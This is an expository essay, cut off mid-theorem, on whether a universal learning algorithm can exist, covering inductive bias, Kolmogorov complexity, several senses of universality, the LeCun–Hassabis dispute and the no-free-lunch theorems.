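# Whether a universal learning algorithm exists and what determines learned behaviour

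## What a learning algorithm is and what it must assume

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns data or experience into a rule for predicting or acting. Such procedures produce spam filters, chatbots and programs that get better at chess by playing it. Could one learning algorithm do well on every problem, or at least on every problem that matters to anyone? What makes the behaviour a system learns correct? It may be enough to get the objective right (the quantity that training pushes up or down), along with any limits on what the system may do, or the algorithm, the data and the preferences built into the learner may matter too.

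These two questions are connected because, if no algorithm is best everywhere, an algorithm that does well on some problem succeeds partly because of something else. The possible causes are the problem, the data, the learner's built-in preferences, and the specification, which consists of the objective and the limits on action. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a best learner in at least one sense of "best", and Ben David (2024), in slides for a machine learning summer school, adds that no learning is possible without prior knowledge of the task. Anyone who holds that the specification mainly determines whether learned behaviour is correct therefore has to explain why the other causes matter so little.

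### From data to a predictor

Formally, a learning algorithm is a function that returns another function. It takes a set of data and returns either a predictor, which gives an answer for each new case, or a policy, which gives an action for each situation. In everyday speech, people use "the algorithm" for both the training procedure and the function it returns. In spam filtering, for example, the training procedure reads old messages that users have marked as spam or not spam and returns a filter, which then sorts new mail.

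A procedure could store every old message and have the filter look up new mail in the list. Such a filter makes no mistakes on the old messages, so its training error, the error on the data it learned from, is zero. It is useless on spam with new wording, so its test error, the error on new cases, is high. Generalisation means doing well on cases that were not in the training data. This filter instead overfits, meaning that it fits the training data closely but predicts poorly on new cases.

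*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example small enough to count by hand. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8, and 11 goes to 11, and must predict what 0 goes to.

The straight line f(x) = x fits all three observations and predicts 0. So does the cubic curve

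f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

because the product on the right vanishes at 4, at 8 and at 11. At 0 the product is −352. The arithmetic here wraps round at 19, as hours wrap round at 12 on a clock, and −352 comes out as 9. Both rules have a training error of zero, yet they disagree about 0 and about each of the other fifteen inputs the learner has not seen. Nor are they the only contenders. About 288 quintillion functions agree with the three observations, and those functions divide equally among the nineteen possible answers for 0. Most people guess 0 all the same.

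One defence of the guess depends on the size of the hypothesis class, the set of candidate rules from which the algorithm picks. This little world has 361 straight lines (nineteen slopes times nineteen intercepts) and 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. Some polynomial in the larger class would have matched any three values the learner had seen, so finding one that matches is no evidence that it is the right rule. But some line fits only about one in nineteen of the possible triples of values, so a fit is mildly surprising and gives some reason to trust the result if the learner was restricted to lines in advance. More generally, statistical learning theory shows that with a small enough class and enough data, test error probably stays close to training error.

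Ebtekar and colleagues then construct a rival class of the same size, made up of 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, including the cubic above. The class looks rigged, and they admit that they took its leading terms from the cubic. But the two classes are formally symmetric, because each does well if it contains the truth and badly if the other does. A small class that contains no good approximation to the truth leads to underfitting, where even the training error is high. According to the theory, choosing a small class guards against overfitting, but the theory doesn't determine which small class to choose.

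### Inductive bias

Choosing the line requires an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition in 1980, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the observations. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition and broaden it to include anything that influences which hypotheses a learner defines or selects. They distinguish representational biases, which concern what the learner can express, from procedural biases, which concern how it searches. "Bias" is not a criticism here. A learner without any would have to treat all 288 quintillion functions alike and could do no better on 0 than guess at random.

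A bias can rule out some functions entirely or merely favour some over others, and this difference has changed how researchers think about large models. The older advice was to rule functions out, by using a model no more expressive than the problem needs. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) illustrates this advice with points that come from a polynomial of degree three plus a little random noise. A polynomial of degree eight passes closer to the training points than one of degree three but predicts new points less accurately, because it also fits the noise.

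Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks the rule blames the wrong thing. Take a polynomial of very high degree and train it to minimise

(misfit to the data) + Σ γʲwⱼ²,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is a number greater than 1, so that the charge for using a term rises steeply with its degree. If the points lie on a straight line, countless settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, but the line is the cheapest and the training procedure returns it. If the points really do curve, the model can still bend. Wilson fitted polynomials of degree 2, of degree 15, and of degree 15 with this penalty to three problems of differing complexity, a hundred times over, with training sets of various sizes. The penalised version matched or beat the other two throughout. A penalised polynomial of degree 150 could even fit pure noise exactly while still giving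 a reasonable account of data that had structure in it. So a model's ability to fit noise does not by itself show that it will generalise badly. Toy problems like these prove little about neural networks directly, though they do break the supposed link between flexibility and overfitting.

With neural networks, often nobody has written the preference down as a formula. A large network can fit its training data perfectly in many ways, yet training tends to find one that predicts well. The review *Deep learning* (2021) offers the working hypothesis that the training algorithm selects among models that fit equally well. If so, part of what a network learns depends on details of the training procedure, which an engineer may have chosen for speed.

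The past success of a bias is not enough to justify relying on it in future. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the underlying argument in 1748, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*. He observed that we can suppose without contradiction that the sun will not rise tomorrow, so logic alone cannot justify inferring future cases from past ones. Appealing to the past success of such inferences is circular, because it assumes that the future will resemble the past. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* notes that a significant number of philosophers have accepted the problem as insoluble. Hume never doubted that people draw these inferences, and attributed them to custom.

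### Three settings for learning

In the most common setting, the learner receives labelled examples, each pairing an input with its correct answer, such as a message with the word "spam". The usual assumption is that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution, and that the test cases come from the same distribution. Many of the guarantees in learning theory depend on this assumption and no longer apply when the distribution changes between training and use.

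Sequence prediction does not use it. The learner sees the opening of a sequence, assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, sees which symbol comes, and then repeats this for the next one. Each symbol tests the forecast made just before it and then joins the data, so there is no separate test set. A common measure of loss is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the learner gave to the symbol that occurred. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives a loss of ten bits. Hume's sunrise can be treated as sequence prediction, with a long run of 1s and the next symbol unknown. The basic training of a language model is also sequence prediction, since the model learns to predict the next fragment of text.

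In reinforcement learning the learner acts. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, sets out the standard vocabulary. At each time step an agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action from those available in that state. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. A policy π gives, for each state s, the probability π(a|s) of choosing each action a. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected return, which adds up future rewards and counts distant ones for less:

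Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1 (unrelated to Wilson's γ). At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step for ever is worth 10 in total, and at γ = 0 only the next reward counts.

Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. When the battery is low, it may search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. When the battery is high, it may only search or wait, because the designers excluded recharging as foolish in that state. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and it needs rescue. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a complete policy for this robot. Excluding recharging is a simple example of an action constraint, a limit on what the agent may do that designers impose separately from the reward.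 Here it only saves the robot some wasted trials, but a designer could also use a constraint to forbid something that the reward would favour.

This setting differs from the others in two ways. The agent's own choices determine what data it gets, so a robot that never tries waiting never finds out what waiting is worth. The agent also receives only a score, not the right answers. Sutton and Barto therefore warn designers to reward only what they want achieved. A chess program that earned points for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. They suggest putting knowledge about how to play elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial policy, which is one place to put inductive bias.

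### Computability and the length of programs

Preferring the line to the cubic feels like preferring the simple to the complicated, and the most ambitious theories of universal learning are attempts to make that preference exact. They rely on two ideas from the theory of computation. A function is computable if some program, given any input, finishes after a finite time with the right output. Some well-defined functions are not computable. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish. No program can do this for every program.

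The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Suppose one string consists of a million 1s, and another records a million tosses of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A one-line program can print the 1s using only a few fixed instructions and the number one million, which takes about 20 binary digits. A program can always print the coin tosses by quoting the whole string, which takes slightly over a million bits, and there is almost certainly no program much shorter than that. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) explains this by counting programs. There are so few short ones that fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. The chance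 of saving more than 20 bits on the coin tosses is therefore below one in a million. The digits of π look as disorderly as coin tosses, but their complexity is low because a short program generates them.

The definition depends on the programming language. A program written in one language will run in another with a translator in front of it, so switching languages changes K(x) by at most the length of the translator, however long x is. That difference hardly matters for a million digits, but with only three data points the choice of language may decide which of two rules counts as simpler.

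K is not computable. Suppose a program could calculate it. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would have printed a string that no program that short can print. We also can't compute K by trying every candidate program, because some run forever and there is no general way to tell which, as *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) explains. We can approximate K from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the shortest so far to have printed x, a method *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) also describes. The estimate falls towards K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has reached that value. Ordinary file compression gives a rougher but usable upper limit.

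Program length bears on learning through a bound that Wilson sets out. Let h be a hypothesis, n the number of independent examples, and δ a small probability of being misled by an unlucky sample. For an error rate that runs from 0 to 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where "test error" means the expected error on fresh examples from the same source. Take a hypothesis with a 1,000-bit program, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The square root then comes to about 0.06, so the error on new cases is at most six percentage points above the error in training. The number of hypotheses the learner could have considered appears nowhere in the formula, which is why the bound can cover models with billions of parameters, provided they compress well. It leaves open whether any short program fits the data in the first place. For most of the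 288 quintillion functions in the example of Ebtekar and colleagues, none much shorter than a plain list of the values does.

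## Five meanings of "universal learner"

Researchers use "universal" in at least five ways, so whether a learner that favours short programs counts as universal depends on which meaning is intended. One meaning is broad enough to include an ordinary histogram, while another is so strict that no learner can satisfy it.

- Representation: for any function, some setting of the learner's parameters comes as close to that function as you like.
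- Success on a fixed budget: there is an amount of data after which the learner does well on every problem.
- Eventual success: on every problem the learner does well after some amount of data, but the amount varies from problem to problem and has no upper limit.
- Competitiveness: on any data, the learner does nearly as well as every computable learner.
- Practical breadth: with the same settings throughout, the learner does well on the tasks people care about.

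"Does well" needs a number, and for the examples below it means an error rate under 5 per cent on new cases.

### What a learner can represent

The best-known theorems with "universal" in their name concern only representation. A universal approximation theorem for neural networks guarantees that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any positive error tolerance, some large enough network stays within that tolerance everywhere in the region. Ebtekar and colleagues note that people often cite these theorems to explain why neural networks work well in practice. They call this explanation misleading because equivalent theorems hold for Gaussian kernel methods, which add up bell-shaped bumps, and even for histograms.

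A histogram here divides the range of inputs into bins and gives one constant answer within each bin. A thousand equal bins are enough to approximate a function on the interval from 0 to 1 to within 0.0005 everywhere, provided its slope is never steeper than 1. But twenty data points leave at least 980 of those bins empty, and the theorem does not determine what to put in them. The problem is much worse for pictures, because dividing the brightness of each of a hundred pixels into ten levels gives 10¹⁰⁰ bins, almost all of which will never contain a data point.

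The theorem holds exactly in the earlier puzzle about functions on the numbers 0 to 18, because polynomials of degree 18 or less can reproduce every function there. That class cannot underfit, but it does not narrow down the answer for 0. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, theory seems able to rule out underfitting or overfitting without assumptions about the problem, but not both.

The theorems also allow the network to be as large as it needs to be. The classic approximation theorems require only two layers, but in an older IEEE Spectrum interview, *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*, LeCun said that a two-layer network fed raw pixels would not recognise objects accurately unless it was impractically big. Representation leaves nearly everything about learning open, but it is still worth having, because a learner that cannot come near the truth will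 fail whatever data it gets.

### One deadline for all problems, or one for each

Success on a fixed budget and eventual success use the same words in a different order. Write n for the number of examples:

Fixed budget: there is an n such that, for every problem, the error after n examples is under 5 per cent.

Eventual success: for every problem, there is an n such that the error after n examples is under 5 per cent.

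In the first statement someone has to name n before seeing the problem. In the second, n can depend on the problem.

A lookup table separates the two. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, each with one correct label, and the learner stores every pair it sees and answers 0 for any number it has not seen. If the examples come at random from the first N whole numbers, all equally likely, the share of inputs still missing from the table after n examples is on average

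(1 − 1/N)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−n/N).

This falls to 5 per cent when n is about three times N, so the table needs about 3,000 examples if N is 1,000 and 3 million if N is 1 million. Every such problem has some sufficient n, even if some numbers are more likely than others, but no single n works for all of them. For any n, if N is 1,000n and every correct label is 1, the table will be wrong on at least 99.9 per cent of inputs.

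The example depends on the inputs being whole numbers. An exact measurement, such as a length with unlimited decimal places, practically never recurs, so a lookup table for lengths would never improve. Other learners do eventually succeed on such problems, which statisticians call universal consistency. If there are only a thousand possible inputs, enough examples will cover nearly all the ones that matter, and even the lookup table meets the stronger standard. Success with a fixed number of examples becomes impossible only when the possible inputs far outnumber the examples, as they usually do with photographs, sentences or medical scans. The no-free-lunch theorems state this impossibility precisely.

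A guarantee of eventual success is of little use to anyone with a deadline, because it doesn't specify how much data is needed. A hospital with 10,000 labelled scans can't tell from it whether 10,000 is enough. Without some assumption about the problem, no one can calculate the required number in advance.

### Competitiveness and practical breadth

Competitiveness means predicting nearly as well as the best forecaster in a given collection, rather than reaching a fixed standard of accuracy. It is easiest to state for sequence prediction with logarithmic loss. The learner gives each forecaster a starting weight and predicts with the weighted mixture of them all. If a forecaster has starting weight w, the mixture gives the whole sequence at least w times the probability that the forecaster gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds the forecaster's by at most log₂(1/w)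 bits. A forecaster with a weight of 1/1,024 can therefore beat the mixture by at most ten bits in total, however long the sequence is.

This total is a bound on regret, which is how much more loss a predictor suffers than a rival on the same data. The bound needs no assumption about where the data come from, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that an adversary could choose them. But a competitive learner may still predict badly. On fair coin tosses, even the best forecaster loses one bit per toss on average, and a learner that does the same satisfies the definition. The word "every" in the definition is also a problem, because a mixture over all programs is not computable.

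No theorem defines practical breadth, because somebody has to list the tasks people care about. The "master algorithm" of the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, a single learner that could derive all knowledge from data, would be universal in this sense, since Domingos has in mind the actual world and not every conceivable one. The settings must stay fixed across tasks because an engineer who chooses a new network size and learning rate for each task does part of the learning, and the success is then due to both the engineer and the algorithm.

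### Where the algorithm ends and the data begin

All five definitions assume that it is clear what counts as the algorithm. A program might train a thousand different learners on one part of the data, test each on another part, and keep whichever makes the fewest errors. This program takes in data and returns a predictor, so by the formal definition it is one learning algorithm, which includes all the learners and the rule for choosing between them. Ebtekar and colleagues mention an automated search of this sort, over network designs, as an example of an established method that anyone can use.

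Such a program is competitive with the best learner on its menu, and its inductive bias comes from whoever wrote that menu. Suppose it has 10,000 independent test examples for choosing among the thousand learners. With 95 per cent confidence, every learner's measured error rate is within about 2.3 percentage points of its true one, so the winner is at most about 4.6 points worse than the best learner available. The guarantee doesn't help if everything on the menu is bad, and putting everything on the menu doesn't help either. In the nineteen-number example, suppose a statistician draws functions at random from those that fit the three observations and tests each on two further inputs. One in 361 will pass, so a few hundred tries should find one. On the remaining fourteen inputs, this function is still right only one time in nineteen, because passing the test has no bearing on them when all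 functions are equally likely.

A lookup table raises a different problem if someone fills it in beforehand. A table that paired every task people care about with a good solution would do well on all of them with fixed settings, so it would meet the wording of practical breadth while learning nothing. Nobody could write such a table without already having the answers. Ebtekar and colleagues use this point to decide which rival methods a learner should have to match. They call a method "accessible" if a short program can produce it from information already available, which rules out a method that has next year's sporting results written into its code. A test of practical breadth can show learning only if it includes tasks whose answers the algorithm's designers did not have.

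The hardest case is a pretrained model that learns from its prompt. If a prompt contains three dates, each rewritten in an unfamiliar format, and then a fourth date, a language model will usually rewrite the fourth in the same way. Its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning, and there are two reasonable accounts of it. In one, the algorithm is the training procedure, the data are the training text, and the prompt is only an input. In the other, the trained model is the algorithm, the prompt is the data, and the weights are part of the model's inductive bias.

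The model learns the date format from three examples on the second account, but on the first it also had billions of sentences, some of which probably contained dates in odd formats. Ebtekar and colleagues allow for this by treating the training text, or the weights, as background information and comparing learners that have the same background. In their example, someone who has memorised *Hamlet* needs only the words "Text of Hamlet" to specify the whole play, while someone who doesn't know it needs the full text. The length of a prompt is similarly a poor measure of how much a model had to learn. Anyone who claims that a pretrained model is a universal learner therefore has to specify which account they are using, because the two involve very different amounts of data.

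### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men at length. Much of their disagreement comes from using different senses of universality.

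In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun argues that people who speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI) mean human-level AI, and wrongly assume that human intelligence is general. Evolution shaped human intelligence for survival, and a $30 gadget can beat most of us at chess. LeCun gave a more mathematical version of the argument in an earlier interview, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of sorting the possible signals into two classes, and the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of them. LeCun then imagines a device that always scrambles the pixels in the same way before they reach the brain. He says the visual cortex could never learn to see through it, because signals from neighbouring points would arrive at neurons that aren't connected to each other.

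The scrambling example is good evidence that the visual cortex has a strong inductive bias. An artificial network that connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer would learn equally well with or without the device, though on ordinary pictures it typically needs more data than a network with local connections. Whether the example shows a limit on human intelligence again depends on what counts as the algorithm. The visual cortex alone could not undo the scrambling, but a person with a computer could, by recording many scrambled images and using the correlations between pixels to work out which ones belong side by side.

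The same ambiguity affects the argument about chess. LeCun is judging the unaided brain when he says humans lack the memory to search through enough moves. Hassabis counts what people build with their brains, and answers that it is amazing they could invent chess at all, along with science and the 747, using ones that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Hassabis concedes that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, which is the point LeCun's supporters usually take from the no-free-lunch theorems. He claims that a general architecture can in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". Since "enough" can vary with the thing learned, he is claiming eventual success on computable problems, not success with a fixed amount of time, memory and data.

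Hassabis's reason is that brains and the large models behind current AI are approximate Turing machines, so they can in principle run any program. This supports a claim about representation, which is weaker than a claim about learning. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but without software it learns nothing. To learn a rule, a system must also find the right program from examples, and being able to run that program does not guarantee finding it. In sequence prediction, Hassabis's claim is literally false. For any computable predictor, a second program can run the predictor at each step and output whichever symbol the predictor gave the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Such sequences are contrived, so this objection weakens Hassabis's wording more than his defence of the broad range of human learning.

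LeCun and three colleagues replied in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that they confuse the two terms. They take universal intelligence to be the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses it, to be the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They argue that humans have neither, mainly because real people have finite memory, time and attention, and can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. But this is an argument about fixed budgets, a point Hassabis had already conceded. They call the question of what a brain could do under idealised conditions legitimate but beside the point.

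Goldfeder and colleagues also argue for specialisation. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should beat it. This would follow if effort spent on one task never helped with another. But they accept that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, and can do harm when they compete for the same capacity. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

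The argument concerns trained systems. A learning algorithm that starts afresh on each task does not have to divide its energy between all the tasks it might have faced. Goldfeder and colleagues say that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. They may be right, but one training procedure could still produce both. Much of their paper is compatible with that. They agree with the computer scientist Richard Sutton that methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. They expect designers to need less and less knowledge of proteins, while the finished system still benefits from working only on proteins. They do reject a single architecture for everything, partly because it would imply that AI had stopped evolving. That is a reason to keep looking for better methods, but it is not evidence against the breadth of existing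 ones.

They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, and they leave "useful" for others to define. This is practical breadth with an added measure of learning speed, and it is very general by ordinary standards. Hassabis could accept it as a goal without giving up much besides the term "AGI".

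The two sides still disagree about how far human adaptability extends, and about whether one broad system or a collection of specialists will get further. They disagree less about the promise of language models than the tone of their exchange suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that both men, in separate remarks at Davos in January 2026, said large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. By May, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun was saying that real intelligence appears in solving new problems without prior training. That criterion would exclude the prefilled lookup table, but it is harder to apply to a pretrained model or a person, since both bring a great deal of prior knowledge to any problem that is new to them.

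## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

There are several no-free-lunch theorems that rest on different assumptions, though people often cite them as a single result. Some show that all learners have the same average score over every possible problem. Others show that an adversary who examines a learner can pick a problem on which it will fail. David Wolpert, who proved several of the averaging results in the 1990s, credits the name to the computer scientist D. Haussler.

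### Counting the functions that fit

The averaging results come down to counting. Suppose there are four inputs, numbered 1 to 4, and the right answer for each is either yes or no. There are sixteen possible functions. With Y for yes and N for no, and the four answers in order, they are:

YYYY, YYYN, YYNY, YYNN, YNYY, YNYN, YNNY, YNNN, NYYY, NYYN, NYNY, NYNN, NNYY, NNYN, NNNY, NNNN.

A learner finds out that the answers for inputs 1 and 2 are both yes, so only the first four functions on the list still fit. The table shows how many mistakes each of the four possible predictions about inputs 3 and 4 would contain.

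| True function | Predicts yes, yes | Predicts yes, no | Predicts no, yes | Predicts no, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YYYY | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| YYYN | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| YYNY | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| YYNN | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every column contains one 0, two 1s and one 2, so a learner that sees two yeses in a row and predicts yes again does no better over the four functions than one that predicts no.

In general, suppose there are N inputs, k possible outputs, and n inputs whose outputs the learner has observed. A function that fits the observations must match them on those n inputs but can take any of the k values on each of the others, so k^(N−n) functions fit. If we also fix the value at one unseen input, N−n−1 inputs remain free, and k^(N−n−1) functions fit. That number is the same whichever value we fix, so exactly 1/k of the functions that fit the observations take each possible value at the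 unseen input.

In Ebtekar and colleagues' example, N and k are both 19 and n is 3. The data fit 19¹⁶ functions, the 288 quintillion mentioned earlier, and each possible value at 0 occurs in exactly 19¹⁵ of them, about 15 quintillion. Any algorithm that depends only on the training data must make the same prediction for all 19¹⁶ functions, because they all produce the same data, so its prediction at 0 is right for one function in nineteen. More data does not help with the inputs that remain unobserved. Even if the learner has observed eighteen of the nineteen inputs and every observation fits f(x) = x, nineteen functions are still possible, one for each value at the last input.

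A Bayesian statistician who starts by giving every function the same probability reaches the same result. The observations rule out the functions that do not fit them and leave the rest equally probable, so each answer for 0 still has a probability of 1/19.

The count also works for sequence prediction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who tries to predict on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods, since a method must specify a guess for each of the seven records of earlier mornings the person might have, including the empty record on the first morning. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.

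### Wolpert and Schaffer on learning from examples

Wolpert's best-known version appeared in 1996, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. It concerns off-training-set error, the error rate on inputs that did not occur in the training data. Wolpert showed that for any two algorithms A and B, "as many" target functions favour A as favour B, where the quotation marks allow for some weighting of the targets. This applies even to cross-validation, which tests learners on held-back data and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the most errors, yet by Wolpert's count each method outperforms the other equally often.

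Sterkenburg and Grünwald state the averaging result exactly, in a form that also covers noisy labels. They take a finite set of inputs, with any probability distribution over them. For each input, they independently draw the probability that its label is 1, uniformly from 0 to 1. They then draw a training sample too small to cover all the inputs and run any learning algorithm on it. Averaged over all these draws, the algorithm's error on inputs outside the sample is exactly 1/2. As in the table, this is because the probability that an unseen input has label 1 averages one half, whatever the sample contained.

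The restriction to unseen inputs matters in small examples. Over all four inputs of the yes/no case, a learner that repeats the answers it was shown has an average error of 1/4, and one that contradicts them has an average error of 3/4. So remembering data is worthwhile under any assumptions, at least when the labels contain no noise. With realistic numbers of inputs, excluding the ones already seen usually makes almost no difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that the expected off-training-set error and the expected ordinary error differ by less than about one part in a million when each input consists of 40 yes/no features, every combination is equally likely, and there are fewer than a million examples.

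Cullen Schaffer published a related result in 1994 as a "conservation law for generalization performance". It concerns the total performance of a single algorithm, whereas Wolpert's theorem compares two. If performance means accuracy above or below chance, an algorithm's gains on some problems exactly cancel its losses on others. In the yes/no table, each prediction scores 50 points above chance on one function, 50 below on another, and zero on the remaining two. Schaffer's setting is somewhat narrower, since Wolpert allows algorithms that make random choices.

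Both results assume a uniform average, in which every way of labelling the unseen inputs counts equally. R. Bharat Rao and two colleagues showed in 1995 that performance is also conserved under some uneven averages, but only if the average keeps a certain symmetry between the labellings. The theorems do not show whether any such average describes the problems people actually face.

The results also depend on how one scores mistakes. Wolpert pointed out in a working paper that some algorithms beat others on average under quadratic loss, which is the square of the distance between the prediction and the truth. In the nineteen-value example, a learner that always answers 9 has an average squared error of 30 on unseen inputs, while one that always answers 0 has an average of 111, because the middle of the range is never very far from the truth. This advantage does not come from learning, since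 a learner can answer 9 without looking at any data.

Learning theory seems at first to contradict all this. Empirical risk minimisation is the method of choosing, from a fixed class of rules, the one with the fewest errors on the training data. If the class contains M rules and there are n independent examples, its expected error is at most

√[ln M / (2n)]

above that of the best rule in the class. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most training errors, comes equally close to the worst rule. For a thousand rules and 10,000 examples the margin is about 1.9 percentage points. These guarantees hold for every distribution of data, so it seems that one method must be much better than the other. Yet according to the averaging theorem, they tie.

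Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the conflict by comparing the best and worst rules in the class. One method finds nearly the best rule and the other nearly the worst, yet when nearly all inputs are unseen, both have an average error of about 50 per cent under the uniform average. The best rule must therefore average at least about 48 per cent error, and the worst at most about 52. On a typical problem in this average, the two rules are almost equally useless. The tie therefore doesn't extend to a problem for which the class contains a good rule.

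Before the 1996 paper, Wolpert had proved more generally, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, that reasoning from first principles cannot justify a link between reproducing the training set and predicting well outside it. Anyone who fits a function to data and relies on its predictions is therefore assuming something about the physical universe.

### Searching for the best candidate

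In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem about search. A search algorithm looks for a good item among many candidates, such as a cheap delivery route or a strong design for a bridge. It tries a candidate, measures how good it is, and uses the results so far to choose the next one. Unlike learning by example, search has no training set, and the algorithm is scored on the candidates it has tried.

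Their first theorem is that, for any two search algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ_f P(d_m | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d_m | f, m, a₂).

Here f is a cost function, which assigns a cost to every candidate, and Σ_f sums over all possible cost functions. P(d_m | f, m, a₁) is the probability that algorithm a₁, after trying m different candidates on f, has found exactly the costs listed in d_m, in that order. The equation holds for every possible list, so it also holds for any score calculated from the list, such as the lowest cost found in the first hundred trials. Averaged over all cost functions, an algorithm that always moves towards higher costs finds low ones as quickly as one that moves towards lower costs. A second theorem extends the result to costs that change during the search.

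The proof for algorithms without random choices is short. Suppose such an algorithm tries every candidate once and records the costs in order. Anyone who knows the algorithm can work out from this list which candidate had which cost, because the algorithm's first choice is fixed, the first cost determines its second choice, and so on. Two different cost functions therefore can't produce the same list. Since there are exactly as many possible lists as cost functions, each list comes from exactly one cost function, whatever the algorithm.

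For example, if there are three candidates and each has a value of 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. Suppose the aim is to find a 1. Any algorithm finds one on the first try for four of the functions, on the second for two and on the third for one. The remaining function has no 1. The theorem requires that an algorithm never try the same candidate twice, since one that kept returning to its first candidate would do worse.

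The theorem holds under a weaker assumption than that all cost functions are equally likely. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint, and separately Thomas English, later identified the exact condition. For a collection of equally likely functions, all search algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the collection is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling any function's values among the candidates always produces a function in the collection. When functions have unequal probabilities, the condition is that every shuffled version of a function is exactly as probable as the original.

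The three functions 100, 010 and 001, each with a single 1 in a different position, form a collection that is closed under permutation. Any algorithm finds the 1 in one try for one of these functions, two tries for another and three for the remaining one, so the average is two. Removing 001 leaves a collection that is not closed. An algorithm that tries the positions in the order 1, 2, 3 now needs 1.5 tries on average, and one that uses the order 3, 1, 2 needs 2.5. Only 15 of the 255 non-empty collections of the eight functions are closed under permutation.

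The set of smooth functions also fails the condition. Suppose the candidates stand in a row and neighbouring costs never differ by more than 1. The costs 0, 1, 2 satisfy this rule, but swapping the last two gives 0, 2, 1, which doesn't. Some search algorithms must therefore beat others on smooth functions, although we can't tell which from the condition alone.

Wolpert and Macready themselves found an exception in 2005, in problems they called coevolutionary. These include self-play, where a search algorithm pits players against one another and then names a champion to face other opponents. Suppose there are two players, A and B, and two possible opponents. Each game ends in a win or a loss, and a champion's score is its worst result. The algorithm has seen A lose to the first opponent. The other three results are unknown, so eight sets of results are possible. A's worst result is a loss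 in all eight, but B wins both its games in two of them, so naming B is better on average. This requires no assumption about the players. The earlier theorem doesn't apply because it requires the score to depend only on the observed results, and here the score also depends on the choice of champion and on games the search has not observed.

### An adversary who has seen the learner

The theorem that most directly addresses universal learners doesn't involve an average over problems in its statement. It is Theorem 5.1 in the 2014 textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. Lecture slides from NTUA, the National Technical University of Athens, reproduce it with its constants. Take any learning algorithm for yes/no problems, and any number of examples n smaller than half the number of possible inputs. There is then a problem with two properties:

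- Some rule solves the problem with no errors.
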